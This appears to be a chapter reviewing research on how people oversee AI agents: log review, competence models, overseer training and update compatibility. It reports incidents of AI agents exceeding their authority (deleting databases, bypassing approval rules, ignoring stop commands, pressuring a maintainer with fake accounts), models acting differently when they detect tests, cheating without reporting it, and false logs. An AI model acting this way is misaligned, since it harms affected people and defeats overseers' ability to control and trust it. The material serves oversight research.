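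### Where checking the work runs out

Some work is too hard for the overseer to check. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another's answer step by step before accepting or rejecting it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the verifying model's decisions were close to chance because it lacked the necessary knowledge. Breaking an argument into small steps doesn't help a checker who can't judge the steps. People may have the same problem, as the students who judged answers to the Indian entrance exam did.

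People who lack the relevant skill may also check very little. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) found only three attempts to verify the data when people new to data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT. Participants missed some errors and often couldn't repair the ones they noticed. One person's small adjustment "completely wrecked the entire chart". By contrast, in a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026).

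Other work has no answer to check when the decision is made. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same recommendation, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Nobody could have verified the recommendation in advance, and even the outcome doesn't show whether it was reasonable. An overseer can check the facts in the application and the arithmetic. Beyond that, they have to judge the AI by its record on many similar loans, and a belief based on that record is a competence model.

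Volume also limits direct checking. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 1,000 answers would take nearly 13 hours against the full articles and about nine against selected paragraphs. An overseer with less time has to choose which answers to check, and a competence model becomes useful again for making that choice, as in the earlier example with 1,000 outputs.

Checking finished work also cannot prevent harm that happens along the way, such as the deletion of Alexey Grigorev's database. To prevent that, he would have had to recognise that the command needed checking, and check it before it ran.

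## Overseeing agents that carry out long tasks

Grigorev lost his database partway through a job meant to produce a working website. An agent on a long job may take hundreds of actions, most of them harmless, before it produces a result to check. The overseer has to notice the few harmful ones, often while doing other work.

### What changes over many steps

Errors build up over a long task. Suppose each step has a chance ε of introducing an error that the agent never corrects, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that a task of n steps ends without an error is

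(1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate may fall more slowly than this. But an overseer who has only watched an agent do short tasks will expect too much of it on long ones, unless their mental model of its competence accounts for task length.

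Long tasks also produce long logs. An overseer who can recognise a bad step will still miss it if it is step 140 and they stop reading at step 30. Task knowledge still matters, but a competence model (an understanding of what the agent does well and badly) becomes more valuable because it helps the overseer choose which part of the log to read.

An agent's side effects, such as spending money or sending messages, happen before there is a result to check. Knowing what a good result looks like therefore helps an overseer less than knowing in advance what the agent can access and which actions it takes without asking, which is part of a process model.

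The overseer also has to choose when to look. Suppose a check takes c minutes and always finds an error, and each step done after an error takes w minutes to redo. Checking every k steps costs c ÷ k minutes per step. An error falls on average halfway between two checks, so it wastes about ε × w × k ÷ 2 minutes per step. The total is smallest when

k = √(2c ÷ (ε × w))

If a check takes half a minute and redoing a step takes one minute, the overseer should check every ten steps when the error rate is 1%, and every five when it is 4%. Someone who believes the rate is 1% when it is really 4% will check half as often as they should, but by this calculation they will spend only about a quarter more time than necessary on checking and redoing steps. A rough model of the agent's competence is therefore good enough for deciding how often to check work that can be redone. The overseer also needs to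 know which steps can't be undone, and check those before the agent takes them.

### Reading an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how well people find errors in an AI agent's logs. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and runs code. Its log contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

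In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In another task, the log falsely recorded that the agent had added three items to a food order. The order contained only two, but the participant believed the log, and reading the entry more carefully would not have revealed the error.

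For the second study, the researchers summarised finished runs in three ways. A flowchart showed the sequence of actions. A text with citations justified the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants could always open the full log.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
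|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification on both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't seem to have just made them more suspicious. But each summary came with its own three tasks, and those tasks may not have been equally hard.

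Participants' reasons are more informative than their scores. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An agent can still execute a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution. An overseer who understands an agent's general approach may therefore mistake checking that approach for checking the work.

In the third study, 12 new people compared the original log with one that added a specification, highlights and links between the two. Each person judged four answers with each log, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the averages in the paper.

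| | Original log | New log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught exactly as many errors with either log. Overall accuracy rose slightly with the new log, from 73% to 77%, because people raised two fewer false alarms. They also caught errors faster, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The change in confidence is more worrying, because doubt was no longer a sign that someone had missed an error. With the original log, people who wrongly accepted an answer were less sure than people who rightly accepted one, but with the new log the two groups were equally sure.

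The checklist may partly explain this result. The researchers wrote it by hand but followed the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for any requirement the log wrongly recorded as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also point out that participants could use the browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a real difference between the logs.

Some participants in the first study thought that with more time they would learn what the agent could do and where to focus their checks. They could have learned, for example, how it handled residency when it priced tickets. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State. For the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere. An overseer who had learned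 from the museum that the agent treats users as residents would be wrong about the aquarium. An overseer who suspected that the agent takes whichever option needs the fewest clicks would have predicted both assumptions and could look for similar ones elsewhere. Two cases are too few to establish that rule, but they show how a process model could help overseers predict errors that a list of past failures would miss.

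### Developers' rules of thumb

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Most rarely watched an agent while it ran. They put their effort in beforehand, by restricting what the agent could do, agreeing a plan with it and dividing the job into small pieces, and then reviewed the result.

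Dividing the job into pieces reduces the number of steps over which errors can build up. The developer also needs a model of the agent's competence to judge which pieces need detailed instructions. One developer described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right. Another had noticed that an agent "starts doing random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. Developers who know this can prevent some failures by keeping tasks short, even if they would not recognise those failures in a log.

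For the final review, the developers relied on four rules of thumb. The last column suggests when each would let an error through.

| Rule of thumb | Work it saves | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan shows what it did | Following each action | The agent departs from the plan or carries out a step badly |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | Reading the code | The tests leave out the faulty case |
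| A quick look will reveal problems | Detailed review | The error is small, or something is missing |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar matters | Learning a new language or library | Only an expert would see the mistake |

The rule about unfamiliar matters is the most troubling because it leads people to trust the agent most where they have the least task knowledge. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that they could not judge Go code well. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. This helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, as with two human reviewers.

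Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count the errors that these rules let through. *Looks Fine to Me* found that programmers mostly missed defects because they chose the wrong check, which suggests that trusting a passed test is risky, but the developers in Dhanorkar's study may have had better tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents. People who oversee longer tasks may behave differently.

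### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that reviewing an agent's output can't catch all of its errors, and that relying on agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them.

The case against reviewing only an agent's outputs is strong and hardly needs an experiment to support it. An agent can delete a file or expose private data and still deliver a correct answer that shows no sign of what happened. Testing before release can't cover every sequence of actions either, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has listed. These points support reviewing an agent's actions as well as its outputs, but they don't show that the overseer must understand how the agent chooses those actions.

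The claim about skills begins with Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite newer studies that link extended AI use to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Developers also describe approving an agent's requests without paying much attention.

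This evidence makes the claim plausible, but most of it concerns other kinds of automation or other uses of AI. Mitchell and colleagues don't cite a study that tracked how many failures people caught while overseeing agents over time. Much of their direct evidence about coding agents comes from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and Passi is an author of both papers.

If they are right, overseers would mainly lose task knowledge. Overseers who no longer write code may become worse at recognising bad code, even as they learn over months with the agent where it tends to fail. In the earlier formula for expected failures caught, their chance of recognising an error would fall but they would choose better what to review, so the total could rise or fall.

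They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, simplified accounts. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

The paper suggests that people record their own judgment before they see the agent's, that agents stop for confirmation before consequential actions, and that organisations rotate overseers and have them regularly do the work without AI. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether overseers still catch them, while acknowledging that this is a form of workplace surveillance. Planted errors would provide the hit rate that most of this research lacks, although an organisation would also have to count false alarms. Most of these ideas come from research on other technologies, and the paper does not test them on overseers of agents.

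Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a person can evaluate a search result at leisure, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of carrying out a plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

### Wrong beliefs about what an agent can do

Reports of real incidents give some idea of what overseers get wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. They define agents broadly, and in about two thirds of the incidents a person was involved at each step, as in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. In the most common kind of failure, with 261 incidents, the agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated.

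The researchers coded what the reports described, not what people were thinking, so the beliefs in the table are inferences.

| What happened | What the person probably believed |
|---|---|
| A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 | It would only report what it found |
| A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds, using an access token issued for managing web domains | The token could not delete data |
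| An agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours | The rule would also stop the agent |
| A director of AI alignment at Meta repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting emails, but it deleted more than 200 | The agent would obey a command to stop |
| Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's | The chatbot's description of its own access was true |

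Most of these beliefs concern permissions and controls, not how a language model reasons. They are a small part of a process model, and overseers can check them by looking up what an access token allows or trying the stop command on a harmless task. Overseers need this knowledge before the task starts, because nobody can step in during a deletion that takes nine seconds. Of the 60 incidents in which people saw a failure but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved highly autonomous agents.

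Overseers could have caught other failures without knowing anything about the agent. An agent from the company Lovable wrote access controls with the logic reversed, so they blocked authorised users and admitted unauthorised ones. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw. Anyone who had tried to log in as an unauthorised user would have found it.

These reports can't show how often wrong beliefs cause failures. The databases contain incidents that attracted publicity and leave out cases where an accurate belief prevented harm. The cause of an incident can also be uncertain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public records usually lack the agent's logs and reasoning. Without them, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a coding agent misunderstood an error message or never received it.

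### Does past behaviour predict what an agent will do?

An agent's behaviour can vary with its circumstances even when its permissions stay the same. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that gives good personalised advice until it can't reach the customer's order history, and then gives generic advice. An overseer who knows this can predict the change. Changes that build up slowly are harder to foresee. Wang and colleagues describe a Claude agent that ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock until the business went broke. An overseer who saw only its first sales would have had little reason to expect this.

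An agent's behaviour could also depend on a feature that an overseer would have no reason to consider. Suppose a coding agent completes 16% of difficult items when the user says the code is for a video game, but only 10% of equally difficult items when the user says it is for an advertising company. Suppose also that the agent never mentions the difference.

An overseer's mental model of the agent's competence would probably leave out the effect of the code's purpose, because purpose is not an obvious reason for code to fail. Someone who had learned the agent's success rate from video game work would expect it to complete 16 of 100 advertising items, but it would complete only 10. The shortfall would be a silent failure because it would look the same as ordinary failure on hard tasks. One person could not easily discover it from experience either. If the items were independent, an overseer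 would need to see about 490 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

A good record on one kind of behaviour may also be a poor guide to another. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The test covers only one kind of failure, so it doesn't show that Astra is more dependable in general. The AI policy news site Transformer reported that Astra can detect when it is being evaluated. If a model behaves differently in tests, its results predict only how it will behave when it detects a test.

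A more serious case arose in July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes models acting against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had given the model internet access and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

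Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

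These results show that an agent can give sensible answers about what it considers acceptable, and that those answers can still fail to predict its actions. An overseer might reasonably ask such questions to learn how the agent will behave, but they test what it says in a conversation about the task, which can differ from what it does during the task.

Past behaviour can still help overseers anticipate failures. Anthropic reviewed other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and identified two recurring problems. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier safety reports. An overseer who had read those reports would have known what kind of failure to expect, but could have underestimated how serious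 it would be.

An improvement is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this scenario because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. Only better training would give an overseer a good reason to check less in real use.

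Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. In other tests, AISI examined whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Someone who watched Mythos Preview in 30 such situations would have about an 11% chance of never seeing it continue the sabotage.

### Trusting an agent's account of itself

If experience is a poor guide to such behaviour, asking the agent afterwards whether it did anything wrong may not reliably reveal it either. AISI has tested models for cheating, by which it means pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Earlier research also found that written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's answers.

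Asking can still be worthwhile, but a confession is much more informative than a denial. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of tasks, admits it half of the time when asked, and never confesses to something it didn't do. A confession then settles the matter. A denial only lowers the chance that it cheated from 10% to about 5%, because

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053

If the agent admitted cheating only one time in ten, the chance that it had cheated would still be about 9% after a denial. How much a denial should reassure an overseer therefore depends on how often the agent admits cheating when it has cheated. The overseer can learn that rate only from cases where someone found out the truth in another way.

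A record that the agent did not write can supply that truth. AISI discovered its July incident because its security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The team needed to know what normal traffic looked like, but it did not need to predict what the agents would do or to believe anything they reported. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then some of the agents had already carried out sustained activity against real people and organisations.

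## How overseers gain accurate knowledge, and how it goes out of date

AISI's security team recognised the unusual transfers because it knew what normal traffic looked like. Overseers can gain this kind of knowledge by doing the work themselves, by using a system for months, by seeing its failures in training or by reading about them. Researchers have tried all of these, but have often measured what people knew afterwards rather than whether they caught more failures. This knowledge can also go out of date when a developer replaces the AI.

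### Doing the work by hand

The manual training experiment that Rouse and Morris described is the best evidence that doing a job helps people monitor a machine that does it. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, had 18 people either steer a cursor to follow a moving target or watch an autopilot do it. Several times in each trial, the system changed so that the cursor became much harder to hold steady, and participants had to pull a trigger when they noticed. An earlier paper by Kessel and Wickens, *The Internal Model*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment.

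| Group | First three days | Next three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered by hand | Watched the autopilot |
| 2 | Watched the autopilot | Steered by hand |
| 3 | Watched the autopilot | Watched the autopilot |

The researchers scored detection with

score = 10 × A − average response time in seconds

where A is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A takes false alarms into account, so people couldn't get a high score just by pulling the trigger more often.

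People who steered detected the changes faster and more accurately than people who watched. They could feel the change through the stick and test the system with small movements, while people watching an autopilot could do neither. When the first group switched to watching, it still did better than people who were watching for the first time. Familiarity with the laboratory probably doesn't explain this, because the third group did not improve in its second three days of watching. Watching first helped people much less when they began to steer. Any advantage was brief and not statistically significant.

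The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had about six people. There is also some conflicting evidence on whether people detect failures better while in control. A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes results from Ephrath and Curry (1977) that seemed to favour automatic control. But whether past practice helps someone who now only watches, as overseers usually do, is a separate question.

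If past practice does help, automation gradually removes the practice that gives overseers their skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The former operators would also get worse, because physical skills fade without use and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall. A company whose first overseers of coding agents are experienced programmers could therefore get good results for years without learning much about how well their successors will do.

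Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, according to Bainbridge, because people understand and remember little theory unless they put it into practice. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so she thought training should cover general strategies for working out what is wrong. She pointed out that the most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

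### Meeting failures in training

A simulator can at least show people the failures that designers know about. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

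The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail. In training, it missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the test, it missed two faults and later gave one false diagnosis.

| Error in the test | Students who had only received a warning | Students who had also met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
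| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had seen the aid miss two faults in training did much better the first time it missed one in the test. By the second time, the other students had nearly caught up, because they had now experienced a failure too. The training therefore seems to have taught students what they would otherwise have learned from one harmful failure on the job. Students who had seen missed faults in training also worked somewhat harder, looking up about a third more readings per minute while the aid reported no problem. Bahner and colleagues don't report how often either group raised false alarms.

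The training did not make students any less likely to follow a false diagnosis. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely between alarms. In both experiments, students learned which function had failed and continued to trust the other one. This is sensible if the functions fail independently, but it means an overseer trained on one kind of error may be no better prepared for another.

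A larger study also found that people were less likely to follow a false diagnosis if they had already seen a failure of the same kind. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave 88 students a similar task, which ended with the aid giving a false diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier false diagnosis (5%). Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. All the students had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, which may be one reason far fewer of them followed the false advice than in the other experiment.

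Of the 11 students who followed it, five had looked at every reading they needed to tell that it was wrong, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what the readings meant. Training that only makes people check more would not have helped them.

In both experiments, experiencing a failure cut errors of the same kind by more than three quarters, a bigger effect on detection than almost any explanation of an AI has produced. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. That is right if "prevent" means eliminate, since some students who had already experienced a failure still made errors.

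An organisation could also plant errors during real work. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because its operators would stop trusting it. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, one early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, and after 15 correct diagnoses they still trusted it less than students who had seen no failure. However, the students who had seen the failure checked the aid more thoroughly without taking significantly longer, so their lower trust was not obviously bad.

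### Learning from months of use

Most drivers receive no such training and learn about their cars by using them. For *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022), Carney, Gaspar and colleagues followed 37 people for six months after they bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The drivers took the same knowledge test six times.

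| Measure | First week | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Questions on what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Questions on its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence in their answers | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Over six months, twelve drivers' average confidence rose by 18.5 points to 90%, while their average score fell by 3.6 points to 67%. Only the rise in confidence was clearly more than chance. Ordinary driving rarely puts cruise control in a situation it can't handle, so these drivers may have taken months without trouble as proof that they understood it.

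Twenty-seven of the drivers then faced the three hazards that the system had missed in Gaspar and colleagues' simulator study. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. The sample was too small to show that knowledge was useless, since the correlations found in the earlier study would not have been statistically significant with 27 people.

Carney and colleagues also compared these drivers with the strong and weak groups from that earlier study. After six months of use, the drivers scored between the two groups on the knowledge test. They reacted to the off-centre vehicle about as fast as the strong group, but significantly more slowly to the motorcycle. A short course on the system's limits may therefore help drivers more than six months of use, although the strong group had also started with better knowledge. The new owners did not use the simulator at the start, so it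 is unknown how much their reactions had improved.

A few unusual events might teach people more about a system's limits than routine use does. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) describes 16 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. They completed four simulator sessions, about a week apart, with five events in each. One group encountered only routine events, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also encountered rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes.

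Drivers who met rare events knew more after every session than the other group. After one session, they knew as much as the other group did after four. This fits the spacecraft experiments, where people learned more from two failures than they had from a warning. But the driving results cover only knowledge, trust and workload, so they don't show whether the better-informed group would have reacted sooner to a failure.

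### Teaching with chosen examples

A teacher who knows where an AI fails can choose examples that cover its errors efficiently. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method based on a simple theory of how people generalise. Let z be a new question, zᵢ an example the person has studied, and K(z, zᵢ) how similar the two seem to that person. The lesson from the example applies if

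K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ

where γᵢ is the degree of similarity the person requires. If no example is similar enough, the person falls back on whatever they believed before. Someone who sets γᵢ too low will apply a lesson too broadly. Someone who sets it too high will miss cases it should cover, like the player who kept accepting advice on small blue circles after learning about small red ones.

The method adds one example at a time, picking the one that should most reduce the joint errors of the person and the AI. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest reduction possible with the same number of examples. The proof assumes that people never apply a lesson to cases where it doesn't hold.

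They tested the method on questions about Wikipedia passages, with 50 online workers in each group. For each question, workers could write an answer or let the AI answer. One group first studied nine examples, received feedback on each and wrote down what they had learned. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| | Taught with examples | Not taught |
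|---|---|---|
| Average score on all questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Score when the person answered | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Score when the person let the AI answer | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 48.9% |

Teaching made no difference to the overall score. People who had studied the examples did better on the questions they answered themselves, but worse on the ones they left to the AI. During the test, only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before choosing whether to use it. The taught group did as well with less information, which counts in favour of the examples, but the experiment can't show whether teaching helps people notice that a particular answer is wrong, because the taught group had no answers to check.

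Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote down the right lessons. Some, for instance, wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians. Participants with accurate lessons scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. The lessons may not explain the whole gap, because more careful people may write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly. Teaching might also have made people worse at topics that the examples left out. Taught participants scored 43 when they let the AI answer on those topics, compared with 57 for untaught participants, but there were so few of these questions that the difference could easily be due to chance.

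The AI in this experiment was also unusually easy to describe, because it was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers built this artificial AI after examining one of the best question-answering systems of the time and finding only a few small regions where it made errors. Half of the participants still failed to learn the pattern. Stringham and colleagues' work on language models, described earlier, suggests that real patterns are harder to learn, since the one weak area they found in GPT-4o contained only about a ninth of its errors.

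### Telling people at the moment they need to know

People don't have to remember a lesson if the warning appears beside the output it applies to. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* tested such warnings with 225 people, who identified birds, satellite images or fake reviews. Each person judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some had an AI they believed was 90% accurate, and some had the same AI with written descriptions of its weaknesses. A description for a spam filter, for example, might give the share of marketing emails it wrongly flags. Ten of the 30 items came from two groups where the AI performed much worse than average, and the descriptions appeared on those ten.

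Descriptions could improve accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's errors on items that had a description, and they relied on the AI more for items that had none. Relying on the AI more is useful when it is more accurate on the items without descriptions, as it was here. It would be harmful if the developer had overlooked a weakness, because people would take the lack of a warning as a sign that the output was safe. People's ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and helpfulness did not change significantly, so a survey of trust would not have shown the benefit.

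This is closer to giving the overseer a good alarm than a better mental model. If the warning appears on exactly the right items, overseers don't have to recognise for themselves that an item belongs to a group the AI handles poorly, which many of the people taught with examples failed to do. But somebody has to sort the items in advance, which is easy for photographs of a particular bird and much harder for an agent's actions on an unfamiliar task. Cabrera and colleagues also recommend keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures, since people begin to ignore constant warnings.

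### When an update makes the overseer wrong

An overseer's knowledge of where an AI fails can go out of date as soon as the AI is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, the group for which the doctor still trusts it.

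They measure this risk with a compatibility score. If h₁ is the old version and h₂ the new one,

C(h₁, h₂) = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

In the assembly-line game, accepting correct advice from the AI earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice loses 16 cents, and pressing "compute" earns nothing. In an example with 100 objects, the old AI is wrong on all 20 blue squares and right on everything else. A player who knows this computes the blue squares and accepts the AI's advice on the rest. An update then raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. A compatible update corrects the AI's errors on five blue squares, while an incompatible one corrects all 20 but introduces errors on 15 red circles.

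| | Old AI | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Compatibility score | – | 80 ÷ 80 = 1 | 65 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.81 |
| Errors caught by a player who keeps the old habit | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Correct advice this player rejects | 0 of 80 | 5 of 85 | 20 of 85 |
| Earnings | 320 cents | 320 cents | 20 cents |

With the incompatible update, the player accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. A newcomer who knew nothing about the AI and accepted everything would earn 100 cents. The experienced player does worse even though the AI has improved overall and still gets 81% of the old successes right. Once the player learns the new pattern, earnings rise to 340 cents.

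Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with real players. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players given a compatible update earned more than they would have with the old AI. Those given an incompatible one earned less, because they had to relearn the error boundary. Their performance later stabilised, but an overseer who doesn't see the result of every decision could keep the old habit for much longer.

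Incompatible updates can easily happen by accident. The researchers trained models on 200 examples, then trained replacements on 5,000, to predict repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The replacements were all better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train a model to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

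A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a significant loss. The score also weights every new error equally, but errors are most dangerous where the overseer has stopped checking. An update that fails only on cases the overseer always reviews would score badly even though it would do little harm.

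### Switching between models that guess at different rates

Overseers face a similar problem when they switch to another company's model. They may have learned what it means when a language model answers a question instead of declining. Some models usually decline questions they can't answer correctly, and others usually guess. A model's guessing rate can be defined as the share of questions it answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly.

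The effect on an overseer depends on how much the model knows. If it answers a share a of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest, then

share of its answers that are wrong = (1 − a)g ÷ [a + (1 − a)g]

The table applies this to four invented models, each of which answers half of the questions correctly.

| Model | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
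|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 38% |
| B | 40% | 29% |
| C | 20% | 17% |
| D | 5% | 5% |

Someone who had worked with model D could reasonably learn to accept factual answers without checking them. With model A, the same habit would let through about eight times as many errors per answer. Someone who moved from A to D would waste time on checks but miss nothing. If two models differ in how much they know, the gap in their error rates could be larger or smaller, and a model that guesses often may still give more correct answers in total. A low guessing rate on factual questions doesn't show that a model will admit when it is stuck on a coding task.

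An overseer can check for such changes by keeping a set of past tasks with known answers and running each new model on them. If the old model got 100 of these right and the new one gets 90 of the same 100 right, compatibility is 0.9, and the ten new errors may share a pattern worth learning. Cabrera and colleagues suggest developers do this work themselves and publish revised descriptions with each update. Their experiment did not include an update, and revised descriptions could cover only failures the developer had already found.
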